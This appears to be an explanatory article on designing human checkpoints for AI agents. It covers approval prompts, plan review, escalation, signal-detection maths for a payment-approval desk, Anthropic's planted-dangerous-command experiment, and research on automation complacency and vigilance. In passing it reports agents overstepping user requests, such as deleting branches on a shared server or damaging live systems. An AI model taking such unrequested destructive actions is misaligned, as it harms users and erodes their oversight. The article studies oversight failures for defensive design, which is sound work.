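# Designing human roles in AI agent workflows so that oversight stays meaningful

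## Human checkpoints in agent workflows and what makes them meaningful

Human oversight of AI agents means placing people in a largely automated process so that they can approve, correct or stop what the software does. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that act on files, accounts or other systems. Organisations use agents to write and run code, answer customers and handle financial transactions, and they usually keep a person in the process as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents took through the AI developer's public interface, and about 73% of them appeared to have a human involved in some way.

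An agent workflow is a work process in which agents do most of the steps and people do some. A checkpoint is a point where a person must or may approve, correct or stop what an agent does, and the overseer is the person whose job includes the checkpoint. A checkpoint is a rubber stamp if the overseer's approvals hardly depend on whether the work is sound. A rubber stamp takes up the overseer's time, catches almost no errors and leaves a record that a human checked the work. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers in this position become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they had no practical means of preventing. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

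### What the overseer has to judge

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in comments to the US standards institute NIST, but definitions generally describe software that decides what actions to take and then takes them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only products that, among other criteria, could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could make changes on a computer as well as describe them.

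An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of filing expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system.

Nobody told the agent what order to work in or what to do with an illegible receipt. As Passi and Singh write, users delegate discretion along with action. An overseer therefore has to judge both whether a step ran properly and whether it was the right step. Anthropic gives an example in which only the choice of step is wrong. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. Nothing malfunctioned and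 the agent stayed within its permissions, so no technical alarm would have gone off.

How much of an agent's work a person checks is a design decision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's capability (how well it performs on tests) from its autonomy (how far it acts without the user). A designer can therefore have a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended.

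### Five kinds of checkpoint

In the simplest checkpoint, the agent stops before a single action, shows it to the user and waits for a yes or no. Users of Anthropic's products can set each type of action to run always, need approval or stay blocked, so that an agent reads a calendar freely but asks before it sends an invitation. Each request is small and concrete, but it comes with little context, and a long task produces dozens of them, which users sometimes tune out. Anthropic stopped using these prompts as the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated classifier now checks each action, and the prompts return if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

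In plan approval, the agent lays out the steps it intends to take, and the overseer edits, accepts or rejects the plan before the agent carries out any of them. One decision covers many actions and concerns the overall approach, where Anthropic finds users most want to exercise judgment. But agents revise their plans when they hit an error or a missing file, so the agent can still take bad steps after the overseer has approved a good plan.

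Review of finished work has a different weakness, which is that a wrong method can produce an acceptable result. Passi and Singh saw this in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and a reviewer who looked only at the output would have passed it. Reviewing the steps as well takes much more work. In another system that Passi and Singh discuss, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Review after the fact also suits a draft report much better than a bank transfer, which may be hard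 to reverse.

Escalation means sending a decision to a person instead of letting the agent proceed. A fixed rule can trigger it, such as one covering any expense above a certain amount, or the agent can stop by itself, as when a hotel charge exceeds a cap that the agent has no information about. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a remote overseer for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The overseer does not watch the vehicles continuously; they refer critical situations to the overseer but make time-critical decisions themselves. Because the overseer has to leave another task and take up a problem that is already under way, the request should include the location, the reason and the possible courses of action. Escalation saves a great deal of attention, but nobody sees the cases the trigger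 misses.

The last kind of checkpoint is monitoring with the power to interrupt. The agent proceeds without waiting for approval, so doing nothing counts as consent. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often than beginners do, and also interrupt it more often. The company interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many faults passed without one.

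Workflows can combine several kinds of human checkpoint. An overseer might approve a plan in the morning, handle escalated cases during the day and review a sample of the results in the evening.

### A payment desk

Suppose agents at a company prepare 400 supplier payments a day. For each payment, an agent reads the invoice, matches it with the order, looks up the supplier's bank details and fills in the transfer. On an average day, 4 of the 400 are faulty, for example because the invoice is a duplicate or the account number came from a fraudster's email. One person approves each payment separately before the money leaves. In a seven-hour working day, that person has 63 seconds per payment if they take no breaks and handle no phone calls or queries.

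### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for effective oversight, which suggest what this person would need to catch the four faulty payments. They derive the conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mitigating risk, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

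The overseer first needs causal power, which is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. At the payment desk, the overseer must be able to hold a payment and have it stay held. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace disregards by default.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, divides the monitoring side of this into three questions: whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. For example, a supplier's new account number may be missing from the approval screen, it may be in small type among forty other fields, or the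 overseer may see it and take it for a routine change. A better screen would help with the first two problems, but the third calls for someone who knows how payment fraud works.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. They consider such oversight ineffective however conscientious the person is, which makes boredom a flaw in the job's design.

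The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A second duty can conflict with that aim. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair selection but also invite only the best-looking candidates. A payment clerk whose bonus depends on paying every supplier by Friday faces a similar conflict.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence and time off the list because both affect oversight through the four conditions already on it. A competent person is more likely to understand the situation and use the available powers well. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and, in extreme cases, too short to press the button. Langer and colleagues adopt the same four factors at Dagstuhl and add that overseers need time, resources and clear roles. For someone designing a checkpoint, the practical list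 is access to information, competence, time, the power to intervene and motivation.

All of this is conceptual argument. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different levels, so their definition doesn't determine whether 63 seconds is enough for a supplier payment. The conditions can help explain why a checkpoint fails, but showing that it works requires looking at results. Gaube and colleagues therefore assess effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

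The overseer at the payment desk controls very few of these conditions, because somebody else chose the screen, the daily volume, the bonus scheme and the rule that one person does nothing but approve. Sociotechnical research studies work organisations as systems of interdependent people and technology, and recommends designing the two together (joint optimization) instead of fitting people around finished technology. Sterz and colleagues draw on work psychology, where an established model ties motivation to varied skills, a whole task, visible significance, autonomy and feedback. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects such principles of work design with the four conditions, on the grounds that a motivating and satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely. The payment desk does badly by the work psychology model because the overseer does one task all day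 and never hears about the faults that got through. Whether remedies from other kinds of work carry over to the oversight of agents is an empirical question.

### Counting faults and approvals

Four quantities describe the results of a checkpoint. N is the number of requests that reach the overseer. The base rate p is the share of requests that are faulty before anyone reviews them. The detection rate d is the share of faulty requests that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of sound requests that the overseer wrongly rejects. Then

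faults caught = N · p · d

approval rate = 1 − [p · d + (1 − p) · f]

The bracket in the second formula adds up the requests the overseer rejects. The overseer rejects faulty requests, which are a share p of the total, at rate d, and sound requests, which are a share 1 − p, at rate f. At the payment desk, N is 400 and p is 0.01, so a perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0) catches 400 · 0.01 · 1 = 4 faults and approves 1 − 0.01 = 99% of all payments.

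A flawless reviewer would therefore approve 99% of payments here, but so would a reviewer who rejected one payment in a hundred at random. The table compares several hypothetical reviewers on an average day.

| Reviewer | d | f | Faults caught | Sound payments rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Skilled but fallible | 75% | 2% | 3 | 7.9 | 97.3% |
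| Equally skilled, reluctant to reject | 36% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 99.5% |
| Rejects 1 in 100 at random | 1% | 1% | 0.04 | 4.0 | 99.0% |
| Rejects 1 in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 0.2 | 19.8 | 95.0% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In these terms, a checkpoint is a rubber stamp when d and f are nearly equal, meaning that the reviewer is about as likely to reject sound work as faulty work. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, since both are then zero. It is also true of the reviewer who rejects 1 in 20 at random, even though that reviewer has the lowest approval rate in the table.

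The two skilled reviewers also differ in how readily they hold a payment. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight, separating sensitivity, or how well a person can tell faulty from sound, from response bias, or how readily the person reports a fault given the same evidence. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity equals z(d) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Both skilled reviewers have a sensitivity of about 2.7, but one needs much stronger evidence before holding a payment. This alone cuts the daily catch from 3 faults to 1.4, and more training in fraud would be the wrong way to fix it.

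Reviewers have ordinary reasons to become reluctant to reject payments. The skilled but fallible reviewer rejects about eleven a day, eight of which turn out to be fine. If each rejection takes ten minutes to sort out, that takes nearly two hours a day and cuts the time left to review each payment from 63 seconds to about 47.

When the share of faulty payments (p) is known, a high approval rate can show that the overseer is missing faults. The overseer cannot catch more faults than the number of payments they reject, so the share of faults they catch (d) is at most (1 − approval rate) / p. If 1% of payments are faulty and the overseer approves 99.5%, at least half of the faults are getting through. But a log of approvals contains neither p nor d. Missed faults are among the approved payments, and an auditor might have to re-check all 389 to find the one that the skilled reviewer lets through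 on an average day. Singapore's IMDA, the government authority behind an official framework for agents, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether the human oversight still works, which counting approvals alone would not establish.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company considers this rate high enough to suggest that many people approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the prompts were faulty. Measuring d requires requests whose faults are known in advance. Anthropic also ran a test of this kind, replacing one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command.

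## What people do when an agent asks for approval

In August 2026 Anthropic published the result of its planted-command test. The company had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

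The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, which now reviews actions in Claude Code by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
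| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the person and the check, and stopped a command whenever either one rejected it, it would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 89.0%, so adding the person stops about 0.6 percentage points more.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. The calculation also assumes that people are as careful when a check screens commands first as when there is none, and they may well relax.

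### Fifty prompts later

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed about the same throughout.

Anthropic does not report how often these testers rejected safe commands, so the 5% figure alone can't show whether they were rubber-stamping. Claude Code users overall reject 3% of prompts, and since most prompts are probably safe, 3% is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. On that assumption, testers were nearly six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, compared with about 2.7 for the skilled reviewers at the payment desk.

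Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and the difference doesn't show that the same people got tired. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly also reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Fatigue is still a natural explanation, and the psychology of monitoring gives good reasons to expect it.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate doesn't show whether about one tester in seven read everything and would have caught nearly any dangerous command, or whether all of them read about one prompt in seven. Planting several commands per person would help distinguish these cases, which matters because an employer would respond to the first by choosing reviewers more carefully and to the second by changing the job.

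### How far the experiment carries over

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows better what the command would destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than someone working alone. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", and real harmful commands often aren't as obvious. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command looks alarming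 only when compared with the request.

An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped like this. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment provides little evidence about such careful reviewers, because it measured what typical testers do with a stream of prompts.

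Independent evidence matters here because Anthropic compared its own product with manual review to justify a new default. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that participants wrote in advance. The written policies blocked the least overreach, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. Participants had set most of their advance rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them mid-task.

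### Approvals in ordinary use

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these approval prompts, and in August it reported 97%, so the rejection rate had more than halved. These figures don't show whether users became less careful, the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users changed.

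Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. Some wrote allow-rules, which let certain types of command run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

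The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. A user who writes a broad rule has in effect approved every later command that matches it, including kinds of command that no agent had yet proposed, but the rate excludes these approvals.

Anthropic also compared the harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions with the automated check. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by its safety systems, and came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.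 The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but it's weaker evidence about cause. The check was optional at the time, so users who turned it on may have differed from those who didn't, or may have used it for different tasks. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in automated sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower even if those sessions were no safer. And since broad allow-rules stay in force in manual mode but not under the check, some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that users were never asked to approve. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that manual approval was preventing a lot of harm that the check let through.

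### What users say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

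More than three quarters of these respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People who reliably did that should catch clearly dangerous commands, yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved one. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the groups are different and the survey recruited volunteers, but what people say about their own vigilance is poor evidence that a checkpoint works.

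Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action, such as running destructive commands or accessing customer data, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% do, and the difference was not statistically significant.

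Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for this, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database while it works and leave no trace in the code it hands over.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of worrying practices, often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without looking, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

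Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it could equally be that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs. All of these figures are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, so the associations are more useful as leads than as estimates.

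### Supervision outside the prompt

Responding to approval requests is only part of how people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the technology company where the researchers worked. These developers put most of their effort in before the agent started and after it finished. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the code.

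Users rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. When they caught an agent going wrong, correcting it midway often failed. One developer described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could skip live monitoring because they had made the tasks so small. Tasks may not stay that small. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A quick look at the end of a 45-minute run has to cover much more work than one at the end of a two-minute run.

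Developers found reviewing finished code tiring, partly because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something else, so they had to check everything again. How closely they reviewed code depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The developers also took shortcuts. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes to see whether it sounded right. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature written in Go, despite not knowing the programming language a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". An auditor would record this as a complete review, although the developer admitted to being unable to judge Go code.

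Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on which faults it can reveal. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied for the research institute Data & Society, an agent had to label whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the analysis with a simple plot of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

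A smaller error can go unnoticed in the same plot. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo knew about this problem because his team tests agents professionally and examines their failures in detail. A biologist who just wanted the result would have had less reason to look for it.

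### How supervision changes with experience

People also change how they supervise as they get used to an agent. In its study of Claude Code use from early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

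Anthropic suggests that newer users seldom need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the numbers, but so do other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Users also all started on manual approval, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

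In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which a model sorted by reason, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, perhaps because such actions were rare or because people missed them. Most of these interruptions seem to have been meant to get the work done properly.

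On Anthropic's public interface, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be dropping it on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. If so, organisations might do better to ask for approval of plans rather than of every command.

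The difference in rejection rates doesn't establish that by itself, because plans and commands differ in how often they are faulty. The skilled but fallible reviewer from the payment desk catches 75% of faults and wrongly rejects 2% of sound work. The formula for the approval rate implies that this reviewer rejects 3% of all requests when 1.4% are faulty and 39% when 51% are faulty. The same person could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures while reviewing plans and commands with equal skill and attention.

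Half of all plans could plausibly need changing, since a plan can be "faulty" merely because the user wanted something else. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues expected to go back and forth over a plan, asking the agent why it had proposed two components or arranged the folders in a certain way. Rejecting a plan in such an exchange is an ordinary request for another draft. By contrast, a user would seldom prefer a different version of a command to run the tests.

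Attention probably does differ between plans and single commands, though. In the planted-command experiment, the detection rate for single commands was 13.6%, far below the 75% in this example. Users also reject 39% of plans, so they can't all be clicking "approve" by reflex and are at least reading many of the plans.

One plausible reason is that approving a plan and approving a command require different knowledge. To approve a plan, users have to judge whether it matches what they want, which they are best placed to know. To approve a command, they have to judge whether it might break something, which may take technical knowledge they lack or a minute of investigation they don't want to spend. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of an agent have to pursue their own goal and oversee the system at the same time. Reading a plan helps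 with both, while reading one more command after dozens of others mostly delays the goal.

The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Base rates could again explain some of the difference, since agents probably misunderstand people more often than they attempt risky or destructive commands.

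Even if people do read plans more carefully, approving a plan may not prevent dangerous actions. "Remove old branches" is a reasonable step in a plan. The user can see the danger only in the command that carries it out, which lists the branches to be removed, and by then they have already approved the plan. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. One said they just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.

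No one has run an equivalent of Anthropic's experiment on plans. A researcher could plant a harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan and count how many people object to that step in particular. Until someone does, we know from the 39% figure that users often want a different plan, but not whether they would notice a dangerous one.

The record of rejections is also hard to interpret because it may not show whether a user was refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users make this distinction. Someone who refuses a command to delete a folder may object to deleting that folder, or may think the agent has misunderstood the task. If the agent receives only a "no", it may look for another way to do the same thing and prompt the user again.

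## Why attention fails when people monitor reliable automation

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and fatigue is only one possible reason. Psychologists who study how people monitor machines have found several others. Four mechanisms matter most for checkpoints, and each leads to a different prediction about the person who approves 400 payments a day.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | When the payment reviewer should miss more faults |
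|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The reviewer checks the agent's work less often than its failures warrant | When the agent has been right for a long time and other tasks compete for attention |
| Automation bias | The reviewer follows the agent's recommendation, or its silence, in place of their own check | When the agent wrongly reports that the bank details match |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection falls the longer the reviewer watches for rare events | Late in a long stretch without a break |
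| Low-prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare | When 1 payment in 100 is faulty instead of 1 in 2, even first thing in the morning |

A reviewer can suffer from all four on the same afternoon, but separating them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a break won't help a reviewer who believes a false note about bank details.

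### Competing tasks and complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

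After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. People therefore missed failures because they had other tasks and the automation's reliability stayed constant, not because the failures were too hard to see.

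The participants were in much the same position as someone who reviews an agent's actions after an automated check, which is a reason to expect that reviewer to relax too.

This result is more worrying for developers than for the payment reviewer, because developers supervise the agent while pursuing a goal of their own, whereas the reviewer only approves payments. The simulator evidence suggests that the reviewer should be fairly safe from complacency until they also have to answer the phone. But the simulator sessions lasted only half an hour, and a seven-hour day of reviewing brings other problems.

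How much of the task is automated also matters. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. In normal operation, more automation meant better performance and a lighter workload. When the automation failed, however, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood less of what was going on. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

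The payment agent has crossed that boundary, since it fills in the transfer and leaves the reviewer to approve it. An agent that only set the invoice beside the order and highlighted discrepancies would not cross it. It would also do less of the work, so the company has to weigh the daily saving from having the agent fill in transfers against worse performance on the rare occasions when the agent is wrong.

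### How attention drifts away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Their model starts with a person's tendency to rely on the automation, which depends on the person's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the automation has been.

The tendency to trust reliable automation does no harm by itself. It turns into neglect when the situation strains attention, especially when manual tasks compete with the automated one. The person then looks at the underlying information less often, or looks without taking it in, and loses track of what the automation is doing. As long as the automation is right, this neglect does no visible harm and frees time for other work, so the tendency grows. It weakens if the person notices a failure.

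Suppose the reviewer usually compares the account number with the supplier file, even though the payment agent displays a note that it has matched the bank details. One busy morning, they skip the comparison for ten payments. If 1% of payments are faulty, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Even after 50 skipped comparisons, there is a 61% chance that none of the payments was faulty. If one was, the reviewer may never hear about it. Having seen no errors, they would naturally conclude that the comparison was a waste of time.

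Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Based on the model, this may be because skipping a check during practice with a reliable system would usually have done no harm. Ten years of experience may therefore have encouraged a reviewer to skip checks.

Automation bias can affect a reviewer who is looking directly at a faulty payment. It leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a transfer because the agent reports that the supplier confirmed a new account. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because no warning appeared. Logging which documents reviewers open could reveal some complacency, but it would miss a reviewer who opened the invoice, saw the discrepancy and assumed the agent had a reason for it.

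According to the review, automation bias also affects experts, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. This is a strong conclusion drawn from work with older decision aids. An AI agent can explain its recommendation in fluent prose, which might help a reviewer find a flaw or might make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. We can't tell from the older experiments which effect is larger.

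### Long watches

The study of vigilance began with airborne radar. During the Second World War, British observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips as a flight went on. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to study the problem.

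In Mackworth's test, people watched a clock hand for two hours to spot rare irregular movements. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually. Many later experiments confirmed the pattern. The decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

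That timetable may not hold at the payment desk, where it would put the reviewer at the low level by about the 33rd of the day's 400 payments. Most vigilance experiments use simple signals that soon disappear, while an invoice stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Experiments with more complex displays have given conflicting results. In one, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A reviewer could therefore perform poorly all day without any decline for an employer to notice.

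The pace of the work has a clearer effect. People detect signals less accurately when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. Experiments typically compare rates of about 5 and 30 events a minute. The payment reviewer sees fewer than one event a minute, while a developer who answers a prompt every ten seconds sees six.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also made the decline much smaller.

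The benefit of the telephone call seems to contradict the simulator experiment, where extra tasks made people miss more. Timing probably explains the difference. A call that interrupts a monotonous watch gives the person a rest, but a call taken while payments keep arriving competes for the same attention. Reviewers should therefore get variety by alternating between tasks, not by handling queries and approvals at the same time.

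### What declines during a watch

Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about how people's performance changes the longer they keep watch. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock whose hand occasionally paused, concluded that people become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from other events. One early proposal was that reluctance is the main change when events come slowly and that sensitivity falls when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for falling sensitivity.

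Reluctance may come from learning, since people often begin a vigilance experiment expecting more signals than there are and adjust as they discover the true rate. Those who practised with frequent signals did better in later tests, whether signals were common or rare. A new payment reviewer who has just finished a fraud course full of forged invoices might likewise start out suspicious and become less so over the first few weeks, without being tired.

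Klein and Feltmate point out that people may also stop paying attention for a while, whether they look away, daydream or doze off. In the data, this can look like a combination of reluctance and poor judgment, even if the person judges perfectly well whenever they are paying attention.

At the payment desk, for example, if the skilled but fallible reviewer daydreams through half the payments and approves them unread, the detection rate falls from 75% to 37.5% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%. The standard formula then gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 instead of 2.7, as though the reviewer had become worse at recognising fraud.

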